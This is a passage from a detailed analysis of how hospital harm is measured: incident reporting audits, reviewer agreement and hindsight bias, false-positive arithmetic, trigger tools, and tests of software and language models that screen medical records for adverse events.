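The wider definition of capture matters a great deal because, according to Fierce Healthcare, the 94 captured events had most often come to light through a review of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Monitoring includes automated alerts, such as those for sepsis, according to TechTarget. If these two groups don't overlap, only about 6 events came to light in any other way. But some events may have belonged to both groups, and staff may also have filed incident reports about some of them, so the number that voluntary reporting found by itself can't be determined from these figures.

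Many hospitals were already using such methods at the time of the first audit. Of the 34 administrators the auditors interviewed then, 18 said they combined staff reports with reviews of medical records, and 17 said they screened administrative data. If a hospital had found an injury only in one of these ways and had not entered it in a reporting system, the 2012 audit would have counted it as missed and the 2025 audit would have counted it as captured.

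Some of the rise from 14% to 35% could therefore come from the change in what the auditors counted. Hospitals probably knew about more of the harm in 2018 than in 2008, and HHS OIG says the result suggests improvement. But the audits are not evidence that staff had become more willing to report. If anything, the improvement seems to have come from hospitals that looked for harm without waiting for a report.

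### Harm that hospitals did not call harm

Hospitals in the second audit gave much the same reasons for missing events as those in the first. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and explained them as known complications or side effects. Staff had found another 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and 4% were discovered only after the patient went home. For a further 16% or 18% (press accounts differ), capturing that kind of event was not standard practice. Several hospitals required staff to report harm only if it led to serious injury or death.

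Hospitals conceded that they should have captured only 8% of the missed events, so by their own rules most of their systems had worked. The auditors and the hospitals disagreed mainly about what the systems were for. A hospital that wants to learn whether someone made a mistake can reasonably leave out a known side effect of a drug the patient needed, but one that wants to know how often its patients suffer harm has to include known side effects and complications, because they are a large part of that harm.

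Leaving out known complications also makes it harder to discover that some of them are avoidable. Suppose 3% of the patients on a ward bleed while taking a blood thinner, and the staff regard this as the normal risk. If a neighbouring ward with similar patients has a rate of 1%, many of the bleeds on the first ward are probably avoidable. But nobody can make that comparison if neither ward records bleeds that look normal.

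Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals 46%, perhaps because teaching hospitals provide more complex care. Hospitals overall were also more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. As in the first audit, serious harm was no more likely to be recorded in their systems than temporary harm.

In response, HHS OIG recommended that AHRQ and CMS align the competing definitions of harm and create a shared classification of harm events. It had asked the same agencies for a list of reportable events 13 years earlier. Both agencies agreed to the new recommendation, but the office's tracker still lists it as open and unimplemented. A separate recommendation, that surveyors prioritize the federal requirement to track harm, was closed without implementation in November 2025.

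### What happened to the harm that hospitals captured

Capturing an event is useful mainly if somebody acts on it. In the first audit, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 captured events and changed a policy or practice after 5, so 5 of the 293 known harm events led to a change. Hospitals don't need to change a policy after every injury, and some had already taken sensible precautions, such as special mattresses against pressure ulcers. Hospitals didn't investigate the other 12 captured events because they thought these were isolated incidents, but that is hard to judge when the system contains only one harm event in seven.

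In the second audit, the auditors had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals investigated a smaller share of the events than in the first audit but made changes after a larger share. The numbers are too small, and too much information is missing, to tell whether hospitals had become better at choosing what to investigate.

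Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* quotes the reasons hospitals gave for not investigating. They believed that nobody could have prevented the harm, that they already knew the cause and had fixed it, or that the event was a known risk of the treatment. The first reason is doubtful, because an investigation might have shown whether the harm was preventable. Even reviewers who study the records closely reach very different conclusions about preventability. Rutberg and colleagues judged 71% of adverse events preventable, partly because they put nearly all hospital infections in that category. They cite an American study by Kennerly and colleagues in which reviewers called only 12.5% of the events that arose in hospital preventable or probably preventable, and another 59% possibly preventable.

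CMS requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national surveillance network, and in October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also had mandatory reporting systems for particular kinds of harm, usually the most serious. The companion memorandum found that 15 of the 94 captured events fell under at least one of these external reporting requirements. Hospitals had reported 5 of the 15, although the auditors counted an event as unreported if the hospital didn't know whether it had been reported.

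Hospitals had reported four of the nine infections that they should have reported to the national network. In one of the five unreported cases, staff believed that the patient had arrived with the infection, but the auditors' physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Deciding whether the hospital had to report it therefore required the same kind of judgment that reviewers make when they decide whether care caused an injury.

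Hospitals did worse with the state systems, reporting one event out of eight. The reported event was severe bleeding, caused by treatment for blood clots, that left the patient with permanent brain damage. The seven unreported events included two cases of permanent harm and two deaths. One of the patients who died had been admitted with sepsis and abdominal pain and then waited five days for an operation to treat dying tissue in the intestine. The hospital had this event in its own system, but staff could not tell the auditors whether the hospital had reported it to the state.

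## How far reviewers agree, and what harm rates can show, 1996 to 2023

Two reviewers may disagree about whether the same record shows harm, yet comparisons between record review and staff reports usually treat reviewers' verdicts as correct. If reviewers see harm where there was none, or miss harm that occurred, a figure such as "a quarter of patients" depends partly on who read the records.

### How often two reviewers agree

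The largest test, *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio, Weaver and colleagues, 1996), used reviews from the Harvard study. It compared 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians, who had worked independently on flagged records from 51 New York hospitals. Thomas and colleagues (2002) ran a smaller test, with three independent reviews of each of 500 records from Utah and Colorado. They found a kappa of about 0.4 for whether an adverse event had occurred, and between 0.19 and 0.23 for whether a negligent one had.

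A kappa of 0.4 means a lot of disagreement about individual patients. Suppose two reviewers each find harm in 100 of 1,000 records. At a kappa of 0.4, they both find harm in only about 46 of the same records, and each finds it in 54 that the other considered free of harm. At 0.65, they both find harm in nearly 70. Either way, each reviewer reports a rate of 10%. Unreliable verdicts are a serious problem when compensating a particular patient or disciplining a particular doctor, but less of one when estimating the rate.

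Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement of patient safety*, pooled 24 studies of reviewer agreement. The average kappa for adverse events was 0.55 with Harvard-style review and 0.65 with the Global Trigger Tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Localio's study was in a group with kappas from 0.40 to 0.57. A 2011 study by Sharek and colleagues, which tested the trigger tool in ten North Carolina hospitals, was in a group with kappas from 0.62 to 0.74.

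Reviewers agreed more in small teams. The pooled kappa was 0.80 in studies with at most five reviewers and just over 0.5 in studies with more. Longer training made no measurable difference, and the small teams had received less of it. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues suggest that people who work closely together settle on a common idea of what counts as harm. But reviewers can also share a mistake. If all five members of a team blame old ulcers whenever a patient on a blood thinner bleeds, they will agree with each other and miss all of those adverse events.

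Checking whether reviewers are right requires comparing their verdicts with evidence from outside the record, such as autopsies or direct observation of care. A 2016 review by Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no study that had done this for either method. The Dutch paper *Design of a retrospective patient record study* had described the Harvard method as proven valid, but the 2016 review found only one study of its validity, which relied on expert opinion of the method. Classen's test of the trigger tool doesn't provide this comparison either, because the fuller review he used as a standard also depended mainly on the record.

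### Agreeing on harm but not on prevention

Reviewers can disagree with their own earlier judgments. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, asked a committee of specialists at a Dutch hospital to reassess 50 records of patients who had died. The committee had judged the same records in earlier years and could not look up its old answers. It found 25 adverse events the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common (kappa 0.64).

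The committee was much less consistent about prevention. Klein and colleagues compare its two verdicts on the same 23 events. It judged 17 (74%) potentially preventable in the first round but only 11 (48%) in the second, and kappa was 0.32. Kappa was 0.64 when the same specialist had studied the record and presented it both times, but 0.03 when a different specialist presented it the second time. These subgroups are too small for the exact values to mean much, but they suggest that the committee's view of prevention depended heavily on who presented the case.

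| Study | Kappa for harm | Kappa for preventability or negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, Utah and Colorado | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues, Harvard-style reviews | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Klein and colleagues, the same committee twice | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The pooled 0.48 in the second row combines somewhat different judgments, because it includes Thomas's figure for negligence and other teams' figures for preventability.

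Reviewers usually agree more about harm than about preventability because the record contains much of the evidence for harm. In the invented case of the woman who bled after an overdose of blood thinner, reviewers can look up the drop in haemoglobin, the transfusion and the drug she was taking. To decide whether the bleed was preventable, they have to imagine what would have happened on the right dose. She had once had an ulcer, so she might have bled anyway. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a good doctor would have prescribed a drug to protect her stomach. Klein and colleagues blame the lack of an agreed definition of preventability for much of the inconsistency.

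One exception to this pattern is a Dutch study, *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units*, which reports a kappa of 0.25 for adverse events and 0.40 for their preventability.

Discussion between reviewers improves reliability less than it seems to. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers discussed their cases and reliability rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. Two reviewers who discuss a case may well agree, but another pair can reach the opposite view. Klein's committee probably did better on harm because mostly the same people discussed the cases both times.

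### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers also know how the case ended, which the doctors could not have known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how easy it was to foresee. The Monday doctor saw a patient with a clot who needed treatment, but to a reviewer who knows that she vomited blood on Wednesday, the old ulcer in her notes looks like an obvious warning.

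Researchers could measure this effect by giving two groups of reviewers the same record with different endings. If reviewers who read that the patient died criticise the Monday order more often than those who read that she recovered, the ending must be the reason, because the records are otherwise identical. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the negligence that the Harvard reviewers saw in fatal cases reflected worse care and how much reflected hindsight.

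Knowing the outcome is also useful. The bleed prompts a careful reviewer to check the dose and find the wrong weight, which was an error whether or not she bled. Hindsight is more of a problem when reviewers judge what a reasonable doctor should have expected than when they establish what happened. Baines and colleagues (2015), who compared adverse events in patients who died with those in patients who survived, list hindsight bias among the standard limitations of record review, but they don't think it had much effect on their findings about which types of event were common.

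This objection applies especially to counts of preventable deaths. Hayward and Hofer made it in the title of a 2001 paper on deaths from medical error, which says that "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". Suppose reviewers think better care would have given 20 patients who died in a hospital a one-in-four chance of survival. A report could accurately list 20 possibly preventable deaths, even though better care would have saved only about five of these patients. If most of the five were already close to death from another disease, better care would have added fewer years of life than even that number suggests. A count of preventable deaths therefore means little unless the reader knows how likely survival had to be, and for how long, for a death to be counted.

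### Why rare verdicts are often wrong

If an event is rare enough, most of the records that even careful reviewers flag will be false positives. Suppose 1% of a hospital's records contain a preventable death, and reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, meaning they find 80% of those records and wrongly flag 3% of the others. Out of 10,000 records, they would correctly flag 80 of the 100 that contain a preventable death and wrongly flag 297 of the 9,900 that do not.

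positive verdicts: 80 + 297 = 377

share that are false: 297 / 377 ≈ 79%

The hospital would report a rate of 3.8%, almost four times the true rate. Perfect sensitivity wouldn't help much, because there would still be 297 false verdicts to 100 true ones.

If the same reviewers look for harm of any kind, and 25% of patients have been harmed, they correctly flag 2,000 of 10,000 records and wrongly flag 225. Their reported rate of 22% is slightly too low, and nine out of ten flags are correct. The objection is therefore much stronger against counts of preventable deaths than against counts of harm in general. The deaths behind the upper estimate in *To Err Is Human* were rarer than those in the example, at about 0.3% of admissions.

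The usual reply is that no study relies on a single verdict. If two reviewers must agree and their errors are independent, false positives in the first example fall from 297 to about 9, and true positives fall from 80 to 64. The hospital then reports 73 preventable deaths instead of 377, when the true number is 100. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a misleading note can mislead both reviewers. Thomas and colleagues found that their rates varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident the reviewers had to be.

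Kappa also falls when what reviewers are looking for is rare. Two reviewers who judge independently, with the accuracy in these examples, would have a kappa of about 0.64 if a quarter of records contained it, but only about 0.16 if 1% did. The rarity of negligence could therefore explain part of the low agreement on it. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no clear link between kappa and the rate of adverse events, but an earlier review by Lilford and colleagues, which covered a wider range of rates, did find one.

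### Harm that reviewers never see

Other mistakes make the count too low. Nurses who screen records miss some triggers, and reviewers cannot find injuries that left no trace in the record.

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, tested the screening at the same Dutch hospital on 100 records of patients who had died. Nurses had originally found at least one trigger in half of these records and none in the other half. The nurses screened all 100 again without seeing the earlier results, and the specialists then read every record.

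In the second screening, the nurses found triggers in 20 of the 50 records that had seemed to have none. The specialists found adverse events in 7 of the 50. In 5 of those 7, the nurses had overlooked a trigger the first time, and the other 2 were missed because of gaps in the trigger list. After adjustment to represent all the hospital's deaths, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 58%, so the specialists received most of the records with harm but also many without any.

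The nurses applied triggers that refer to a definite event more consistently than those that require judgment. Kappa was 0.78 for an unplanned return to the operating room but 0.04 for "other patient complication", which the nurses ticked 5 times in the first round and 27 times in the second. A catch-all item adds a lot of inconsistency, but it can still be worth having because it may catch injuries that nobody thought to list.

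Figures for the accuracy of whole trigger tools are less reliable than they look. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies, 66 of which gave no predictive values. It reports an average sensitivity of 86.6% and an average positive predictive value of 54.5% for the Global Trigger Tool. For Harvard-style screening, it reports a specificity of 11.5%, which would mean that screeners flag nearly nine out of ten unharmed patients.

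That number comes from a single Spanish study and doesn't fit the study's other results. The study's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values are consistent with one another only if about 42% of the records contained an adverse event, but its reported rate was 11.9%. The researchers probably calculated these values from a selected group of records in which harm was unusually common. This figure doesn't show that Harvard-style screening is useless.

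Even when the injury is in the record, one review method can miss what another finds. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* compared two Swedish teams' reviews of the same 350 orthopaedic admissions, one using the Harvard method and the other the Global Trigger Tool. Together the teams found 160 adverse events. The trigger tool team found 39.1 per 100 admissions, or about 137 in total, so it missed at least 23.

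Neither method can find harm that nobody wrote down. If the woman had felt faint and bruised easily on Tuesday, but nobody had noted it or taken a blood count, her record would have looked normal until she vomited blood. For the same reason, a hospital that persuades its nurses to keep better notes will probably find more harm, even if its care has not changed.

### How much the rate depends on the method

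*Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) combined 54 studies covering 194,470 admissions. The average was 30 adverse events per 100 admissions (95% confidence interval 24 to 37.5), but the rates in individual studies ranged from 2.5 to 140.

The confidence interval describes only how precisely the researchers know the average. Their prediction interval, which estimates the range for one more study in a new setting, ran from 5.4 to 164.7. Someone who knows only that a hospital is about to use a trigger tool can therefore predict almost nothing about the rate it will find.

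Some of this variation reflects differences between patients. Studies whose patients were over 70 on average found 63.7 events per 100 admissions, and studies of younger patients found 25.9. Other differences come from the method:

| Feature of the study | Events per 100 admissions |
|---|---|
| Reviewers experienced in record review | 40.9 |
| Reviewers without such experience | 12.4 |
| Definition of harm wider than IHI's | 55.3 |
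| Definition similar to IHI's | 29.0 |

Experienced reviewers found more than three times as much harm as inexperienced ones. Experience probably explains only part of this gap, because Eggenschwiler and colleagues compared one feature at a time, and experienced reviewers may have worked in hospitals with sicker patients or fuller records. One study contributed eight samples from African and Middle Eastern countries, with rates between 2.5 and 18.4. These samples lower the average of any group that includes them. Still, Eggenschwiler and colleagues note that Sharek's team also found experienced reviewers missed less.

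Much of the variation remains unexplained because researchers left out basic details of their methods. In 82% of the samples, they did not say whether they had counted harm from omissions, and in 69% they did not say what period they had searched for harm. Estimates of how much of the harm was preventable ranged from 7% to 93%, making them even less informative than the rates of harm.

### Four American estimates

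Studies that used similar methods on large samples in the United States differ much less:

| Study | Patients | Records | Patients or admissions with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues (2010) | Adults in 10 North Carolina hospitals, 2002 to 2007 | 2,341 | 18% |
| Inspector general's 2010 report | Medicare patients nationwide, October 2008 | 780 | 27% |
| Inspector general's 2022 report | Medicare patients nationwide, October 2018 | 770 | 25% |
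| Bates and colleagues (2023) | Patients in 11 Massachusetts hospitals, 12 months | 2,809 | Nearly 25% |

All four used a version of the Global Trigger Tool, but they counted slightly different things. Landrigan's team included harm that patients had suffered before they arrived, which the inspector general's office left out of its 2018 count. Bates's team adapted the tool and added triggers. The inspector general studied only Medicare patients, who are mostly elderly, so the higher nationwide rates don't mean that hospitals became more dangerous after Landrigan's study.

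These studies support a rough estimate that between a sixth and a quarter of patients come to harm, most of them temporarily. At rates this high, a few percent of false positives would not change the estimate much, and any missed injuries would make the true rate higher. The share of harm that hospitals could have prevented is far less certain. Landrigan's reviewers called 62% of the events preventable, and the inspector general's reviewers 43 or 44%. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) acknowledges that such judgments are necessarily subjective.

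### Whether hospitals became safer

The samples are too small to show whether the fall from 27% to 25% reflects slow progress or a decade of safety work that achieved almost nothing. If both are treated as simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 27% to 25%, the auditors would have needed about 7,500 records from each year, roughly ten times as many as they reviewed.

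The reviewers' rules also changed between the two reports. For 2018, the reviewers counted more harm from omissions, used newer definitions of sepsis and kidney injury, and applied fixed thresholds to some kinds of harm that reviewers had previously judged by discussion. The patients had changed too. For example, the share of Medicare patients with chronic kidney disease rose from 12.3% to 24.5%, although better diagnosis may explain some of that increase. Counting more omissions and treating sicker patients would both tend to raise the 2018 rate, so care could have improved more than the two figures suggest. The HHS Office of Inspector General also notes that other government agencies had reported declines in particular types of harm.

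The auditors could have separated the change in rules from the change in care by having the 2018 reviewers reread a sample of the 2008 records under the new rules. Researchers had done something similar when they recounted the Australian data under the American rules.

Landrigan's study used a single method for all six years, which avoids the problem of changing rules. But it covered 2,341 admissions, only about 390 a year. With 18% of patients harmed, chance alone could produce a difference of five percentage points between the first year and the last, so the study could have missed a substantial improvement. Klein and colleagues cite its conclusion that further efforts were needed to improve safety and to monitor it over time.

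A single hospital that keeps the same small team and rules has a better chance of seeing a trend. The main danger is that new reviewers usually become better at finding harm, so a hospital that has just started reviewing could see its measured harm rate rise for a year or two while its care stays the same or improves.

### Why the rates can't rank hospitals

When two hospitals each use their own reviewers, differences between the teams can easily affect the reported harm rates more than differences in care do. Suppose 30% of patients come to harm in one hospital and 36% in another. The safer hospital has an experienced team that finds 90% of the harmed patients, so it reports a rate of 27%. The other has a new team that finds 60%, so it reports about 22% and looks safer. Ranking hospitals by these rates would also penalise those that keep thorough notes or treat older patients, and it would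 give every hospital a reason to choose lenient reviewers.

A central team that reviewed every hospital's records would remove the differences between reviewers, but not the differences in notes and patients. The team would also have to read about 1,250 records from each hospital to have an 80% chance of telling a 25% harm rate from a 30% one. At the Global Trigger Tool's usual pace of 20 records a month, that would take more than five years.

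## Software that searches the record, 2010 to 2026

A program can read every record in a hospital overnight, so the hospital no longer has to rely on a small sample. This matters most for uncommon harm. An injury that happens to one patient in a thousand produces about 20 cases a year in a hospital with 20,000 admissions, and a yearly sample of 240 records usually misses all of them. A program can also flag an injury while the patient is still in hospital and staff remember what happened.

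Searching every record also produces more false alarms. A program that wrongly flags 3% of unharmed patients would flag about 7 records in a sample of 240 but about 600 in a year's admissions, and somebody has to check them.

### Triggers that run every night

The simplest programs look for the same triggers as human reviewers, as the monitor at LDS Hospital did for drug injuries. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies of such programs, nine of them American. Several of the studies came from a group of children's hospitals. Every night, the hospitals' computers listed patients with certain laboratory results or drug levels. An analyst then read each patient's record and interviewed the staff, and specialists reviewed the possible injuries. In the interviews, staff could explain what the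 record left out, which ordinary record review would miss.

Across the 11 studies, the median positive predictive value of a trigger was 40%, but the same trigger could do well in one hospital and badly in another:

| Trigger | Studies | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar | 6 | 16% to 60% |
| Naloxone, which reverses opioids | 5 | 20% to 91% |
| Flumazenil, which reverses some sedatives | 4 | 39% to 83% |
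| Protamine, which reverses the blood thinner heparin | 4 | 0% to 60% |

Protamine can point to a bleed, as in the invented case of the woman given too much blood thinner. But surgical teams also give it routinely at the end of heart operations, so it means little in a hospital that does many of them. Some hospitals flagged any blood-clotting result above 4, while others flagged only results of 6 or more. The lower cut-off catches more bleeding but also flags more patients who are fine.

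Only two of the 11 studies compared the program with people using a trigger tool on the same patients, so the other nine give little evidence of how much harm the programs missed. In one, O'Leary and colleagues (2013) tested a program on 250 patients in an American hospital. When the types of harm that Musy and colleagues list are added up, the program found 46 of 86 adverse events (a sensitivity of 53%), and 51 of its 97 flags were false. It found all five blood clots but neither of the two pressure ulcers, perhaps because staff describe ulcers mainly in written notes. The other study, from Denmark, used software that searched the written text and found 28 of 40 pressure ulcers, with 22 false flags.

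### Triggers for missed diagnoses

An antidote or an abnormal result rarely reveals a missed diagnosis, since a doctor who doesn't suspect a disease may never test for it. Programs can look for suspicious sequences of events instead. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) describes triggers for unexpected returns to an emergency department and for delays in diagnosing cancer. In the Harvard case of the man whose doctor reassured him about his rectal bleeding, a program could have searched for patients with that symptom who had not had a full bowel examination within two months. It might have found him 20 months before his doctors found the cancer.

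Broad triggers of this kind give reviewers many records to read. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* describes a search of visits to five children's emergency departments in 2019. The program flagged children who came back and were admitted within 10 days, who needed more intensive care within 24 hours, or who died within 24 hours. Reviewers dismissed 2,786 of the 2,937 flagged records after a quick look and studied the other 151 closely. They found 76 missed opportunities to improve diagnosis, or one for every 39 flagged records, and more than half of these had harmed the child. The quick look kept the work manageable, but if the reviewers were wrong about 3% of the records they dismissed, they missed more cases than they found.

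A narrower trigger wastes less of the reviewers' time. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* tested one for patients who were admitted to hospital soon after coming to an emergency department with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature. Experts found a missed opportunity in 31 of 104 flagged records (30%). They also found missed opportunities in 39 of 82 records (48%) flagged by a similar trigger for dizziness.

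The researchers then used the experts' verdicts to train a second program to sort the flagged records. It kept 28 of the abdominal pain records, of which 26 were real cases, so the positive predictive value rose from 30% to 93%. For dizziness it rose from 48% to 92%. But the second program also discarded 5 of the 31 real abdominal pain cases and 3 of the 39 real dizziness cases. A program trained on about a hundred records could also do worse at other hospitals.

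### Orders for the wrong patient

Some mistakes leave a trace because the person who made them corrected them. Suppose a doctor has two patients' records open. At 10:02 she orders an antibiotic for Mr Adams. At 10:05 she notices that she is in the wrong record and cancels the order, and at 10:06 she orders the same antibiotic for Mr Brown. Nobody is harmed, and she is unlikely to file a report.

In 2013 Jason Adelman and colleagues published a way to find such slips in a hospital's log of electronic orders. Their measure, called retract-and-reorder, counts an event when three things happen in sequence:

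1. A clinician places an order for a patient.
2. The clinician cancels it within ten minutes.
3. Within the next ten minutes, the same clinician places the same order for a different patient.

To check the measure, the researchers contacted clinicians shortly after the program flagged their orders. Of 223 flagged events, 170 were orders for the wrong patient, a positive predictive value of 76%. A false alarm can occur when a doctor changes her mind about one patient's treatment and then happens to order the same drug for the next patient.

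The check gave no figure for sensitivity, which would be hard to measure. A doctor who never notices the mistake doesn't cancel the order, so the measure misses the slips most likely to hurt someone. It would also have missed the order in the invented case, because the doctor had the right patient but the wrong weight.

The retract-and-reorder measure has a denominator, which voluntary reports lack, because the log contains every order. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 papers and found that it was one of the two most common methods. Researchers also use it to test remedies. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, studied orders in a children's hospital system and found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower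 when the record included the patient's photograph.

That comparison assumes doctors notice the same share of their mistakes with and without a photograph. If photographs also helped doctors notice a wrong order after placing it, the doctors would cancel more of these orders, and the measure would understate the benefit. In September 2026 a group that includes Adelman published *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), which is about building more measures on the same principle.

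### Language models as record reviewers

Rules work well on laboratory results and orders, but staff describe much of the harm in ordinary prose. Language models can read this prose, and several teams have tested them as reviewers.

Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions*, used a large language model to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The task was to determine whether the patient had a clot and whether it had formed in hospital as a result of care. For comparison, six nurses had read the records of 10,066 patients in Calgary and found 40 such cases.

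The median record contained about 17,000 words, so the researchers first used keywords such as "blood clot" to cut it to about 7,000. They then gave four small, openly available models the remaining text, with or without details from the discharge summary, and asked for a yes or no. The model with the best balance, Google's Gemma, found 35 of the 40 cases, and about one in six of its flags was correct. Mistral found all 40, and about one in seven of its flags was correct. With only 40 cases, Mistral's true sensitivity could still be as low as about 91%.

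The article's summary gives 87.5% as the lowest sensitivity of any model, but the detailed results include two runs in which a model called Phi-3 found only 50% and 55% of the cases. Hospital diagnosis codes had a much lower sensitivity than any of the models, at 14.5%, although 37.5% of the patients they identified were real cases. The models' false alarms often occurred because they misread the context, mistaking old clots for new ones or preventive blood thinners for evidence of a clot.

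Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *irAE-GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the harder task of naming every immune-related injury that immune checkpoint inhibitors had caused in each of 442 patients. These cancer drugs help the immune system attack tumours, but they can also make it attack healthy organs. The patients came from two American university hospitals and seven drug trials, and clinicians or trial staff had already identified their injuries.

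Overall sensitivity was 57% at Vanderbilt, 86% at the University of California, San Francisco, and 92% in the trials, and the positive predictive value was about 41% in all three. Vanderbilt's patients had an average of 264 notes each, so one misread note could easily produce a false alarm. The researchers therefore counted an injury there only if the model found it in several notes (18 for GPT-4o). They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these same patients, so the thresholds may work less well on new ones. Every patient in San Francisco had at least one of these injuries, so more of the flags would be false among ordinary patients taking the drugs.

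Bejan and colleagues reread 261 notes that had triggered the false alarms. In 71%, the patient had the medical problem, but the note gave a cause other than the cancer drug, or no cause. In another 17%, the problem was only possible or hypothetical, or someone else had it.

A third approach uses the language model only to extract facts, and ordinary computer code to evaluate them. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues described such a tool in a 2025 preprint and published a revised version in 2026 (*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*). They tested it on 300 American ambulance records of children whose hearts had stopped. Each child needed epinephrine quickly, at 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The model extracts the child's weight, the doses and the times from the record, and the code then applies rules that doctors have checked. A 10-kilogram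 child should get 0.1 milligrams, so if the model finds a dose of 1 milligram, the code reports a tenfold overdose.

Pairs of physicians had reviewed the same records and settled their disagreements by discussion. In the preprint, the tool found 31 of 34 severe overdoses, with 4 false alarms. When the researchers had a language model make the whole judgment itself, it found 32 overdoses but raised 28 false alarms. The rules removed 24 false alarms but caused the tool to miss one more overdose. The tool also found 60 of 68 cases in which a dose came at least ten minutes late, with 18 false alarms.

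In the published version, which used a newer model, sensitivity is 79% instead of 91% for overdoses and 98% instead of 88% for late doses. The tool's accuracy on overdoses is still 97.9% in the summary, but 85% in the detailed results. With 34 overdoses in 300 records, a program that flagged nothing would have been 89% accurate, so the published results probably use a different count of overdoses. Until somebody explains these discrepancies, neither version is a good guide to how the tool would perform elsewhere.

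The design would suit the invented case, in which one page of the record gave the woman's weight as 60 kilograms and another as 90. A model could extract both weights and a rule could compare them, but somebody would have to write that rule first. The rules for epinephrine set the threshold for even a mild overdose at twice the right dose. A threshold like that would miss the woman's overdose, which was one and a half times the right dose.

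### Reviewers with a model's help

Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, tested people working with a model to identify which of 160 cancer patients had developed a skin reaction to a checkpoint inhibitor. One pair of reviewers read the notes unaided. A second pair first saw a verdict from a system built on GPT-4o, with the supporting passages, and could accept or reject it. A dermatologist who specialises in such reactions had set the correct answers.

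The pair with the model had a sensitivity of 91% and a positive predictive value of 86%, compared with 79% and 76% for the unaided pair. Kappa was 0.82 with the model and 0.50 without it. The reviewers also thought they had worked faster, although the article gives the reduction in time both as about half and as a drop from 15 minutes to 10, which is a third.

Some of the higher agreement may have come from the two reviewers seeing the same suggestion. If both tend to accept what the model proposes, they will agree even when it is wrong. Their answers were also closer to the dermatologist's, so the model probably did help. But each group had only two people, and the pair using the model may have been better reviewers. Lu and colleagues could have ruled this out by having each reviewer read half of the records with the model and half without it.

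| Study | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheligeer and colleagues, Gemma | Nurses | 87.5% | 17% |
| Bejan and colleagues | Clinicians or trial staff | 57% to 92% | 41% to 42% |
| Trujillo and colleagues, overdoses, preprint | Pairs of physicians | 91% | 89% |
| Trujillo and colleagues, overdoses, published version | Pairs of physicians | 79% | 85% |
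| Lu and colleagues, unaided reviewers | One dermatologist | 79% | 76% |
| Lu and colleagues, reviewers with the model | One dermatologist | 91% | 86% |

The systems in the table can't be ranked against each other, because they looked for different kinds of harm in different patients. All of them except the tool in Trujillo's published version used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

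### Why most flags can be false

Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, describe a study in which a language model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. These figures fit together if about 1.1% of the patient encounters involved the kind of harm it was looking for. Out of 10,000 encounters, 110 would then involve harm and 9,890 would not:

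correct flags: 110 × 0.95 ≈ 105

false flags: 9,890 × 0.06 ≈ 593

positive predictive value: 105 / (105 + 593) ≈ 15%

The model is right about 94% of the harmless encounters, but there are 90 times as many of these as harmful ones, so its few mistakes about them swamp the correct flags. The same model would look very different if the harm were more or less common:

| Encounters with harm | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Positive predictive value |
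|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 38 | 598 | 6% |
| 1.1% | 105 | 593 | 15% |
| 10% | 950 | 540 | 64% |
| 25% | 2,375 | 450 | 84% |

The first row has the same rate of harm as the Calgary study. More than 6% of Gemma's flags were correct in that study because its specificity was about 98%. The Danish program for pressure ulcers missed 30% of them and had a specificity of only 95%, but more than half of its flags were correct because 8% of the patients had an ulcer.

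When harm is rare, developers gain most by reducing false alarms. In Zitu's example, raising the specificity from 94% to 99% would increase the positive predictive value from 15% to 51%, while raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% would increase it only to 16%.

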